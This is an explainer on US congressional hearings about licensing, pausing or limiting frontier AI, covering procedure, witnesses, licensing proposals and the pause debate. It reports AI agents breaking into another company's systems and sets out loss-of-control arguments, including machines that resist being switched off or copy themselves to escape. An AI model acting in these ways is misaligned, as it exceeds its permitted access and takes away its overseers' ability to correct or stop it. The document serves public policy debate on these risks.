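# US congressional hearings on pausing, licensing or limiting frontier AI development

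## What a congressional hearing can do, and which hearings took up limits on AI

Since the spring of 2023, committees of the United States Congress have questioned AI executives, researchers and former company insiders about whether the government should restrict the development of the most capable AI systems. They have discussed restrictions ranging from compulsory testing to government licences to a halt in development. The best-known sessions took place in the Senate. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, testified at two of them, in May 2023 and May 2025, and turned down an invitation to a third in September 2026.

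Congressional committees hold hearings, normally in public, to collect information. A hearing can put a claim on the record and embarrass people, but requiring a licence or stopping a training run takes a law, or an executive branch acting under powers it already has.

### Five terms

**Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the work of building them. The models that qualify change over time. In the July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official record of two 2023 hearings, Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic presents Claude 2 as a new state-of-the-art model, but by late 2026 it was several generations old.

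A **licensing regime** requires a developer to get government permission, which the government can withdraw, before training or releasing certain models. If the law requires only testing, the developer can proceed after running the tests and reporting the results, unless another rule prevents it. A developer that needs a licence can't proceed until the government approves, even if the government never responds. Proposals differ on whether the licence covers a company or each model. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the July hearing, spoke of licensing "companies that are engaged in high-risk AI development".

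A **pause** is a temporary halt to training models above some level of capability or computing power, so it needs a threshold and a date or condition for ending. People often use the word loosely for a slowdown or an open-ended ban, which are separate proposals.

**Superintelligence** is AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every intellectual task. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, gave senators much the same definition in September 2026. He added in his opening statement, published two days later in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo 2026), that such systems would also be faster and cheaper than people.

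**Loss of control** means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. One of Blumenthal's examples in July 2023 was a machine that resists any attempt to turn it off. A terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a virus is a different danger, usually called misuse, because the system does what its user wants. The July hearing covered both dangers, and a remedy for one may do little about the other.

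### How a hearing works

Congress does much of its detailed work in committees and their subcommittees. Each has a chair from the chamber's majority party and a "ranking member" who leads the minority's side. The chair decides whether and when to hold a hearing, and on what subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025), House chairs must announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, unless the committee votes for shorter notice or the chair and ranking member agree that there is good cause for it. Hearings are open to the public and to cameras unless members vote to close them, for instance to protect national security.

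Members of the minority party cannot convene a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*. So in August 2026, a group of House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, to ask for public hearings on a run of AI security incidents. They wanted the heads of the largest AI companies to testify under oath. The group also wrote directly to the companies with numbered questions and a deadline, but a letter of that kind has no legal force.

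Witnesses testify only by invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a formal letter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a set of guides from Congress's nonpartisan research staff, committees generally aim for a range of views but may choose to hear only one side. If most of the minority party's members on the committee ask before the hearing ends, they are entitled to call their own witnesses on at least one day. Senators seldom invoke this rule because the two parties usually agree on the witness list informally. The House has a similar rule.

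If four out of five witnesses at a hearing favour a measure, that reflects the choices of whoever picked the witnesses at least as much as it reflects expert opinion.

Witnesses send in written testimony first, in the Senate at least a day ahead, and then summarise it aloud. Committees seldom cap the length of the written version, as the Congressional Research Service notes, so it has room for detail that the spoken summary leaves out. The House asks more of witnesses from outside government. They must attach a CV and disclose three kinds of interest:

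- federal grants and contracts related to the subject, over the past 36 months;
- payments from foreign governments related to the subject, over the same period;
- any post, such as a directorship, in an organisation with a stake in the subject.

Members then take turns asking questions, usually alternating between the parties. House rules give each member five minutes with each witness, though a committee can allow some members longer. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule, but several of its committees have adopted a five-minute limit. One long answer can use up most of a member's five minutes, and the next member may well change the subject.

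After a hearing, members can send witnesses written "questions for the record." Committees usually print the answers with the transcript, but the hearing video doesn't include them. Four senators sent Altman questions after his first appearance (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, May volume, 2024), and nine did after his second (Senate Commerce Committee, *Winning the AI Race*, 2025).

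The printed volumes also contain much other material. The May 2023 volume runs past page 1,480, and more than 1,200 of those pages are one report from an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy. Blumenthal submitted it for the record, which does not mean that anyone read it aloud or agreed with it.

Whether witnesses testify under oath depends on the committee. The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses by custom, so Altman and Amodei both testified under oath in 2023. Most Senate committees rarely ask for an oath at a hearing meant to inform legislation. The transcript of Altman's 2025 testimony before the Commerce Committee shows no oath between the chair's introductions and his opening statement. A sworn witness who lies about something material risks prosecution for perjury, though false statements to Congress can also be federal crimes when made without an oath.

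Most people invited to testify accept. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* (2026), most House committees let the chair authorise a subpoena alone, often after consulting or notifying the ranking member, while Senate committees usually require the ranking member's agreement. Most committees in both chambers can also authorise one by majority vote.

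Sam Altman of OpenAI declined to appear at the September 2026 Senate hearing, according to its chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The hearing went ahead without him, even though its central example was a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents at Hugging Face, another AI company.

Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of an open session within 21 business days. Printed volumes take far longer, and those for the May and July 2023 hearings are dated 2024. The best evidence for hearings in the autumn of 2026 is therefore the recordings and the witnesses' written statements, with press reports as a guide to both.

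### From a hearing to a law

A member of Congress has to introduce a bill. A committee then debates and amends it in a session called a markup, and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber. The House and the Senate must both pass the same text, and in the Senate most bills need 60 votes out of 100 to end debate. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

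According to the Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026), a congressional committee may hold a hearing before any bill exists, and it need not base a bill on what it hears or vote on anything afterwards. Committees can also usually vote on a bill without holding a hearing first.

Bills can also stall after a committee approves them. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, complained in May 2025 that seven bills had cleared the committee in 2024 but got stuck in the weeks after that year's election.

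A hearing does not bind the people who take part in it. An executive who tells senators that a licence would be a good idea does not have to act as if one were required, and a senator who calls for a pause may never get to vote on one.

### The main hearings and who held the gavel

Three more terms appear in the table. Independent evaluation means that someone other than a model's developer tests it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Strict liability is legal responsibility for damage without the need to prove fault. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

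| Date | Committee | Chair | Witnesses | Limits discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19, 2023 | Senate Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Joe Manchin (D) | Jason Matheny (RAND), Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Josh Lospinoso (Shift5) | Pause |
| May 16, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, privacy and technology subcommittee | Richard Blumenthal (D) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Licensing regime |
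| July 25, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, same subcommittee | Richard Blumenthal (D) | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Mila), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | Licensing regime, testing and audits |
| September 12, 2023 | Senate Judiciary Committee, same subcommittee | Richard Blumenthal (D) | Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University), William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | Licensing regime |
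| September 17, 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee, same subcommittee | Richard Blumenthal (D) | Helen Toner and William Saunders (both formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google) | Disclosure, independent evaluation |
| May 8, 2025 | Senate Commerce Committee | Ted Cruz (R) | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave), Brad Smith (Microsoft) | Testing rules, preemption |
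| September 30, 2026 | Senate Homeland Security, disaster management subcommittee | Josh Hawley (R) | Marius Hobbhahn (Apollo Research), Chris Painter (METR), Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project), Paul Ohm (Georgetown), Kurt Gaudette (Dragos) | Strict liability, independent evaluation, pause |

As of early December 2026, a cybersecurity subcommittee of the House Homeland Security Committee had scheduled another hearing for December 10, announced in the committee's *Not If, But When*. The hearing's title concerns America's readiness for a major incident, and none of the four listed witnesses is from a company that builds frontier models.

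Each chair in the table belongs to the party that controlled that chamber. In 2023 and 2024 Democrats held the Senate and Republicans the House, so Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee and Hawley was its ranking member. Republicans then won the Senate and kept the House, which gave them every committee chair for 2025 and 2026, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Congressional Investigations in the 119th Congress* (2025).

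The change in party control mattered, but who chairs a particular subcommittee can matter more. Cruz opened the May 2025 hearing by arguing against regulation. Hawley, also a Republican, had helped Blumenthal run the 2023 series, and he called Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn to testify once he chaired a subcommittee himself.

Democrats take over Congress in January 2027 and will then have the power to call hearings. Committees adopt their rules at the start of each Congress, so the procedure for issuing subpoenas could also change.

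### Forums, roundtables and briefings

Accounts of what "Congress heard" about AI also include several other events. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, organised the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed meetings for senators. Technology executives attended, but no committee called them as witnesses and there was no public transcript. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* suggests that the pressure to perform for cameras shaped those sessions, but that description fits hearings much better than closed meetings.

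A roundtable is a looser discussion that Senate committees sometimes hold instead of the usual panel, where witnesses make statements and then take questions. The House session of April 2026 was a roundtable, and its participants' remarks are not hearing testimony.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held a public panel and a private briefing in 2026. Any senator can gather experts and invite colleagues without a chair's approval, but such events carry no subpoena power and no duty to publish a transcript. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the briefing, which Sanders scheduled for September 16. The speakers were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had an hour, and no AI company was on the programme.

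News reports don't always distinguish formal hearings from unofficial ones. *Effective AI governance doesn't slow innovation, AI expert tells House panel* (Revell, 2026) described a session on September 23, 2026 as a House hearing that Ro Khanna led. Khanna, a California Democrat, was then in the minority, so he could have led his party's side of a formal hearing or hosted an unofficial one, but he could not have called a formal hearing himself. Anyone citing the session as testimony should first check the committee's calendar to confirm that it was a formal hearing.

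The New York City Council, which has no part in making federal law, held a session on October 5, 2026, five days after Hawley's hearing. Former AI insiders warned the council of loss of control, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also faced questions (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

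## The case for a federal licence to build frontier AI

Altman suggested in his opening statement to Blumenthal's subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that developers might need a federal licence, and have to run tests, to build or release models "above a threshold of capabilities." Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't remember large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation. Two years later, Fortune (2025) noted, Altman wanted "sensible regulation" that wouldn't slow his industry down.

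Licensing took up only part of a hearing that lasted almost three hours. Blumenthal began by playing a short speech, then told the room that software had cloned his voice and ChatGPT had written the words. Senators also asked about lost jobs, false election information, songwriters' copyright, local newspapers, children's safety and, briefly, a six-month pause in development.

Altman meant the licence for future risks, and he remarked near the end that most of the discussion had concerned current ones. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that requiring labels on AI-generated images didn't need a licensing scheme. Altman agreed and said he had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, AI about as versatile as a person.

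### What Altman and Marcus proposed

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, got the clearest version out of the witnesses. He asked each of them for two or three rules in plain English, as if they were king or queen for a day. Altman gave him three:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away.
- Safety standards would include specific tests that a model must pass before release. One might check whether the model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.
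- Independent experts, working for neither the company nor the agency, would audit whether a model met the standards.

Altman (2023) was more cautious in his written answers that June, *Questions for the Record*. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models. Licence holders might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt up-to-date security. He conceded that it was still undecided exactly which models the rules would cover and how to avoid burdening small firms.

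Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry's methods, made three proposals in reply to Kennedy. The first was a safety review modelled on drug approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A developer would have to make a "safety case" that its system's benefits outweigh its harms, and outside scientists would judge it. The second was an agency to monitor systems in use, with the authority to recall them. The third was funding for research on trustworthy AI.

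A month later, Marcus (2023) added some detail in *Replies to Senate Queries*. Reviewers could demand more data or further safeguards. A small research deployment would need little more than registration, and scrutiny would rise with the number of users. He also wanted developers to license and watermark every generative system they deployed so that investigators could trace harm to its source, which makes this kind of licence closer to registration than to prior approval.

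Altman and Marcus both wanted an agency, but they differed on what should trigger its oversight. Altman's threshold depends on what a model can do, and his licence could apply before training starts. Marcus's depends mainly on how many people will use the product. He told Kennedy that before it reaches 100 million people, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it." A dangerous model that a company kept for its own use would need a licence under Altman's plan but might escape Marcus's review. A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users would need Marcus's review but might not need a licence under Altman's plan.

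In his opening statement, Marcus also called for an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but focused on AI safety. He later told Durbin that the world might need an international agency too. He thought companies would accept this because none of them wants to train a separate model for each of 190 countries. Altman agreed, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and arguing that America's power over the supply of AI chips gave it a way to set standards for other countries. Neither had a plan for the diplomacy, which Marcus said was beyond his role.

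### Why ask permission first

The argument for a licence starts with how quickly a chatbot can reach an enormous audience, before anyone outside the company has examined it. Lawsuits, by contrast, can take a decade or more, Marcus told the subcommittee. His turning point was Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that advised a journalist to get a divorce. Companies had withdrawn two earlier systems, Tay and Galactica, after they ran into trouble, but Microsoft left Sydney on the market. A regulator could have overruled that decision under Marcus's scheme.

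Even the makers of these systems, as Marcus put it, don't entirely understand how they work. Without a licence, the public bears most of the risk from that uncertainty, because a regulator or a victim has to show that a product did harm. A licence instead requires the developer to show that the product is safe enough before selling it. Compulsory testing alone doesn't shift the burden of proof in this way.

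Altman added that there would be few companies to watch, because very few can afford to train frontier models. He told Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, that this had benefits as well as dangers because it made oversight easier. Booker was more worried about the dangers, as was Marcus, who warned of "technocracy combined with oligarchy". A licence doesn't fix that concentration, and a badly designed one would make it worse.

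Several senators gave another reason, that Congress is bad at regulating new technology. They felt they had failed on social media, which grew under Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Durbin observed that the Senate exists to slow things down. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, had concluded that Congress could never keep up with the speed of technology and wanted a standing agency that could.

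Supporters relied heavily on comparisons with industries that already need permission. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and Welch both cited nuclear power. Booker cited cars, which several federal agencies regulate. Altman mentioned air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking in his written answers. These examples are good evidence that licensing is an ordinary way to regulate a dangerous product, and that an industry can survive it.

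They are weaker evidence that an AI regulator would know what to look for. The FDA can judge a drug against the disease it is supposed to treat, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Hirono noted that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She raised this against IBM's proposal to regulate particular uses of AI, and it is a fair argument for licensing the model itself. But the range of uses also means that reviewers can't test everything users will try.

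### How the senators responded

Graham, the keenest on licensing, got Altman to agree that AI tools should need a licence, that an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should issue it, and that the agency should be able to put a company out of business. Marcus agreed about the agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed creating a new agency but accepted that some tools might need a licence.

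Welch said Congress absolutely had to have an agency, and compared the moment to the ones that produced federal regulators for the railroads and Wall Street. The law firm Pillsbury correctly counted Durbin and Booker as supporters too, but they were vaguer. Durbin hoped for "a great U.S. agency" but doubted that Congress would act quickly or knowledgeably enough, and pointed out that such an agency would have no power over AI from abroad. Booker said it was unacceptable for Congress to do little or nothing, and pressed Montgomery until she accepted that something like a specialised monitoring agency might be needed.

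Other senators were more hesitant. Hirono couldn't picture a licensing scheme that would cover such a vast technology, although she accepted Altman's case for licensing once systems became much more powerful. Kennedy called Marcus's suggestion of an FDA-style review "a good one" but said he wasn't sure he agreed with it. He had begun by asking the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress don't understand AI and might hurt it in their enthusiasm to regulate it. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, didn't take a position on a new agency, but when Montgomery said existing regulators could handle the job, Coons replied that they lacked the money and many of the legal powers to do it.

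The hearing's two leaders also had doubts. Hawley said that for 100 years, agencies had usually ended up controlled by the interests they were supposed to regulate. He preferred to let people sue. When Marcus objected that litigation would be too slow, Hawley asked whether it would be slower than Congress.

Blumenthal, who had spent 20 years as Connecticut's attorney general, worried about enforcement. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them." He reckoned that government regulation had produced five failures for every success, including at the FDA and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the two bodies the witnesses had held up as models.

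### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

Less than four months later, Blumenthal and Hawley also proposed a licensing agency. They announced their framework on September 8, 2023, and Blumenthal hoped to have detailed legislation by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023). CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five parts: licensing, legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. The legal accountability part kept Hawley's idea of lawsuits in the plan, alongside the agency he had doubted.

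The text from Senator Blumenthal's office covers two groups of companies. One develops sophisticated general-purpose models, with GPT-4 as the example. The other develops models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Both would have to register with an independent oversight body and give it information about their models. To qualify for a licence, a developer would also have to maintain four programmes:

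- risk management;
- testing before deployment;
- data governance, meaning rules for how it collects and handles data;
- reports of harmful incidents.

The oversight body could audit companies seeking licences and would work with other enforcers. The senators, both former state attorneys general, suggested that current state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules.

WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) interpreted this to mean that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4. If that reading is right, the senators went further than Altman. He had told Hirono in May that he didn't want to require a licence for what models could already do, and GPT-4 was his company's current product.

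In another respect, the framework was less strict than Altman's proposal. He wanted models to have to pass tests, whereas the framework's conditions concern the programmes a company maintains. On a literal reading, a developer with an excellent testing programme could still qualify despite a worrying test result.

Blumenthal presented the plan at the hearing on September 12. In response to colleagues who thought existing law was enough, he argued that having laws on drug safety doesn't remove the need for laws on medical devices. In the discussion, which Miller (2023) published in *Transcript* the next day, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the framework "a very strong and positive step". Smith supported licences for advanced models and high-risk uses, and wanted an independent agency with real power over both. He also wanted different levels of obligation for companies that develop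 AI and companies that deploy it.

Smith added the idea of a safety brake. He argued that a company that wants AI to run the electrical grid, the water supply or all the self-driving cars on the road should have to build in a way to stop the system, much as a circuit breaker cuts off the current in a house. The brake would be used if the decision to license a system turned out to be wrong after the system had gone into service. Smith's examples all came from infrastructure, where operators usually know what switching a system off involves. For a model that runs in many data centres and has thousands of business customers, someone would have to decide which part to switch off and who could do it.

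The other two witnesses gave reasons for caution about licensing. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, could accept stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors, a much narrower measure than a licence for frontier models. He called uncontrollable general AI science fiction. He also said that no country or company controls a choke point in AI development, whereas Altman had told Durbin nearly the opposite about chips. If Dally was right, a federal licence could control little AI development outside American companies.

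Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought the usual remedies were too weak. He said companies turn audits, assessments and certifications into box-checking exercises, and that these are no substitute for liability when AI systems cause harm. Most of the framework's licence conditions are of this type. They could still be useful, but his criticism suggests that the framework would have had to rely heavily on its liability provisions.

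In June 2023 CSET's executive director told the House Science Committee that the country might need a new agency or organisation to check how people use AI and "to license AI software."

The framework was an outline for legislation and lacked the definitions, deadlines and penalties of a bill. A year later, AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, still listed it as proposed in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*.

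### How a licence might work for one model

Suppose a company called Larkfield plans to train L-5, a model more capable than any on the market. The testimony and the framework together roughly indicate what would happen next.

Larkfield first needs to know whether L-5 is over the threshold. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, told Altman in May that any law would have to define what it regulated, and asked him to suggest a definition. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. He added that it would have to change, for instance by falling as developers found more efficient methods.

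Suppose the licensing threshold is 100 units of computing power, and better methods halve the computing needed for any given ability every year. An ability that took 100 units when Congress set the threshold would take 12.5 units three years later. Larkfield's rivals could then build the equivalent of L-5 without a licence, unless someone had lowered the threshold. An agency could do that quickly if the law allowed it, but if the number were in the statute, every change would need another act of Congress.

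Altman preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, which wouldn't shift every time methods improved. But if Larkfield needs a licence before training L-5, there is no model to test yet, so the agency has to rely on a forecast of L-5's abilities or go back to counting computing power. If Larkfield needs a licence only before release, the agency can test L-5 itself, but by then someone could steal it or the company could use it internally.

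Choosing which abilities should require a licence is also hard. When Ossoff pressed for examples, Altman named a model that can persuade or manipulate people and one that could help create new biological agents. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had told senators about a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which people's views changed after they used opinionated language models. The persuasion test might therefore have covered chatbots already on sale, which Altman said he didn't want to license.

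In his written answers, Altman described a third kind of threshold, under which licensing would apply to models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". This is attractive because the threshold would rise as more models were shown to be safe. It would also require an official list of safe models, and Altman didn't say who would keep it.

By late 2026, a developer years behind the leaders could still build a better model than GPT-4, the framework's example of a model that would need a licence. A threshold fixed at that level would cover more companies each year, including many that Altman wanted to leave alone. He told Ossoff that the rules shouldn't stop start-ups, independent researchers or open-source developers, who publish their models for others to download and modify. Marcus warned Welch about regulatory capture, where the rules are so burdensome that only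 big companies can comply. A high threshold is the obvious protection, but it wouldn't help small makers of facial recognition software, which the framework would cover whatever their size.

L-5 is clearly above the licensing threshold, so Larkfield applies for a licence. Under the framework, it registers information about the model and shows that it has the four programmes. Marcus would also require the safety case. Altman asked that any such scheme protect the information companies disclose. This protection is justified because a detailed file on L-5 would be valuable to thieves.

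If Larkfield already held a company-wide licence from its work on L-4, it might be able to start on L-5 at once. Graham asked about licensing tools, which suggests a new licence for each model instead. The proposals also set no fee and no deadline for a decision.

Altman's standards would test models for dangerous abilities such as self-copying, and outside experts would check the results, but he didn't specify a pass mark. When Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of tests that a model has to pass before release, Altman described how OpenAI made such decisions. A safety board reviewed models that seemed much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes the company set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of outputs in a risk category. At other times it waited until its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a point it considered stable. A regulator could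 enforce a percentage against Larkfield, but would have a much harder time arguing in court that understanding of the risks hadn't converged.

Marcus said that a good score may only mean that the model has memorised the answers, if its training data included the test questions or very similar material. Examiners would therefore need to know what Larkfield trained L-5 on. Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on.

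Altman and Marcus differ on how to decide whether to approve a model. Altman's agency would check it against a list of standards, while Marcus's reviewers would weigh its benefits against its harms. If a model promised major medical advances but failed a cybersecurity test, Marcus's reviewers could still approve it, but Altman's agency presumably couldn't.

Either way, the agency would need staff who understood the evidence at least as well as Larkfield's own scientists, a concern Blumenthal raised in May. When Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules, Altman said he loved his current job and offered to recommend other people. The offer was probably well meant, but most of the people best placed to judge frontier models work for the companies that build them, which is how the capture Hawley described can begin.

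The federal government still had no such veto in September 2026. OpenAI was then preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cyber capability, and the Trump administration's review of it was voluntary, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

Once L-5 is on sale, Larkfield has to report harmful incidents, and Marcus's agency continues its monitoring. The framework doesn't define "incident". It mentions audits of companies "seeking licenses", so it isn't entirely clear whether the oversight body could audit them again later.

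Products also change after approval. Marcus told Hirono about Auto-GPT, open-source software that outsiders built within weeks of OpenAI letting ChatGPT use plug-ins. It gave AI systems access to the internet and to source code, and he thought an outside agency should want reassurance about cybersecurity before such a product came out. If an outsider built similar software on L-5, the agency would have to decide whether Larkfield needed a new licence, the outsider needed one, or the old one still covered everything. At the time, OpenAI ran only some of its tests on tweaks to existing models. An agency could adopt the same rule, but even small changes can have large effects.

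Finally, the agency might revoke the licence. Graham and Altman agreed in May that it should have this power, but they didn't discuss the grounds for using it, the right to appeal or any milder penalty. Those details matter because revocation would be drastic. Altman told Booker that many new businesses were building products on OpenAI's models. If Larkfield had customers like these, withdrawing L-5 would hurt all of them at once, and an agency with no milder penalty might hesitate until the harm from the model was very serious.

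If Larkfield had published L-5 for anyone to download, the agency could revoke its licence and stop it from distributing the model, but couldn't recall the copies already downloaded. Dally told the September hearing that AI software can go anywhere in the world "at the press of a button." For an open-source model, the decision before release is therefore close to final. This is a good reason to require a licence at that point, but it also means the requirement would weigh most heavily on open-source developers.

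## The case for pausing or banning the most advanced AI

A licence works only if examiners can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. People who want to stop or slow frontier development doubt that anyone, including the companies, can do that yet. In their view, developers don't understand the systems they build, each system is more capable than the last, and a mistake with a sufficiently capable one might be impossible to undo. They conclude that developers should wait until the science of controlling AI catches up. They disagree about how long to wait, and some think certain systems should never exist.

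### The six-month letter

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They proposed that laboratories and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules. Work on less powerful systems could continue.

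Bengio, Russell, Marcus and Elon Musk signed. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk launched his own AI company that July.

The letter calling for a six-month pause came up at Blumenthal's hearing on May 16. Marcus said he had taken it "spiritually, not literally". He wasn't sure that OpenAI needed to stop training its next model, but he wanted companies to hold back wide release until they had a good safety case. Altman said OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4 and releasing it, wasn't training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. If so, the pause would have had very little effect on OpenAI's plans.

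He opposed it anyway. He thought when a model could go ahead should depend on audits and safety standards, and he asked what would happen after the six months and whether everyone would then pause for another six. He expected that OpenAI would one day find something it didn't understand and have to stop, but said it had not yet seen a reason to.

When the Senate first discussed the letter calling for a pause, Booker told the witnesses that no enforcement body existed to make anyone pause. "Nobody's pausing," he said. "This thing is racing." Marcus, the only signatory on the panel, agreed that a pause was unrealistic. He said he had signed to draw attention to the problem and to shift effort towards trustworthy AI. Blumenthal wanted safeguards but not an outright halt.

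### Russell and Bengio on losing control

Russell explained the reasoning behind the letter more fully in testimony on July 25, 2023, which the Senate Judiciary Committee later printed. He had spent most of the previous decade on what he called the problem of control, or how people can permanently keep power over machines more powerful than they are.

1. Developers no longer design each part of an AI system. They train networks with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, and the way the finished network works remains a mystery to them.
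2. A machine with a badly chosen goal does harm by succeeding. Russell called this the King Midas problem. Social media algorithms trained to maximise clicks, for example, learned to manipulate users.
3. With large language models, the technology behind chatbots, developers don't even know what the goals are. The models learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals on the way.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if someone turns the robot off.
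5. If the machine is also more capable than the people in charge of it, they can't count on being able to stop it.

The argument does not depend on the machine being conscious or malicious. Its weakest point is the move from the third step to the fourth, because a system that imitates people might not pursue any goal for long. This objection was stronger in 2023, when most people used AI to answer questions, than in 2026, when companies train models as agents that work towards a goal for hours.

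Bengio told the same hearing that he and other leading researchers had revised their forecasts. They had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He found the short end worrying because the safeguards would take longer than that to develop. According to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), an unofficial transcript, he listed four things that governments could act on:

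- who has access to powerful systems;
- how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, which researchers call alignment;
- its raw intellectual power, which depends on algorithms, computing power and data;
- the scope of what it can do in the world, directly or through people.

A pause on training would almost only affect the third. Existing models would remain as accessible and as unreliable as before, so even supporters of a pause usually want other rules as well.

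Both men had signed the March letter, but their opening statements in July asked for measures other than a pause. Bengio wanted licences, independent audits and restrictions on systems with unacceptable risks. He also wanted much more safety research, including work in secure laboratories, under international oversight, on defences against rogue AI. He argued that the world should spend at least as much on protecting itself as on making AI more capable.

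Russell supported licensing, outside testing and a national agency. He also proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. He wanted regulators to make companies recall systems that break the rules, for example by defaming real people or helping terrorists build biological weapons. He said developers should not be excused on the grounds that they can't reliably prevent such behaviour.

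Russell's recall rule has a practical advantage over a pause because the regulator only has to show what a model did, and nobody has to predict how capable it will be. But the rule would be much stricter than it sounds. All the leading chatbots of 2023 sometimes invented damaging facts about real people, so a literal version would have taken them all off the market until someone solved the problem. A recall may also come too late for the most serious dangers, and a kill switch offers little protection if a system can resist being switched off.

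Blumenthal had opened that hearing by calling AI development an "inexorable flow" that people could condemn or regret. He proposed an agency that would also invest in countermeasures, and the framework he and Hawley published that September did not include a pause.

### Sanders's proposals

In 2026, Sanders became the main advocate in Congress for stopping AI development. On March 25, he introduced a bill to impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers, which house AI chips. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced the proposal with him. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws meeting several conditions. Gizmodo reported that these included government approval of AI systems before release, protection against higher electricity prices, and policies to prevent job losses. Under the bill, companies could still train new models in their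 existing data centers.

At the end of April, Sanders held a public panel with US-based and Chinese researchers. The best available account is Citizen Portal's *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity* (2026), a machine-written summary that needs checking against the video. For example, it misnames Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, as Zhang Yi. David Krueger of the University of Montreal spoke of an "acute crisis" because researchers had no reliable way to align autonomous agents with human goals. Zeng warned that the public misunderstood the technology, which processes information without anything like human understanding.

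The panellists recalled the 2023 letter and compared the diplomacy they wanted with Cold War arms control. A second summary, Citizen Portal's *Researchers on Sanders panel* (2026), reports that the main danger they described was autonomous agents rather than current chatbots.

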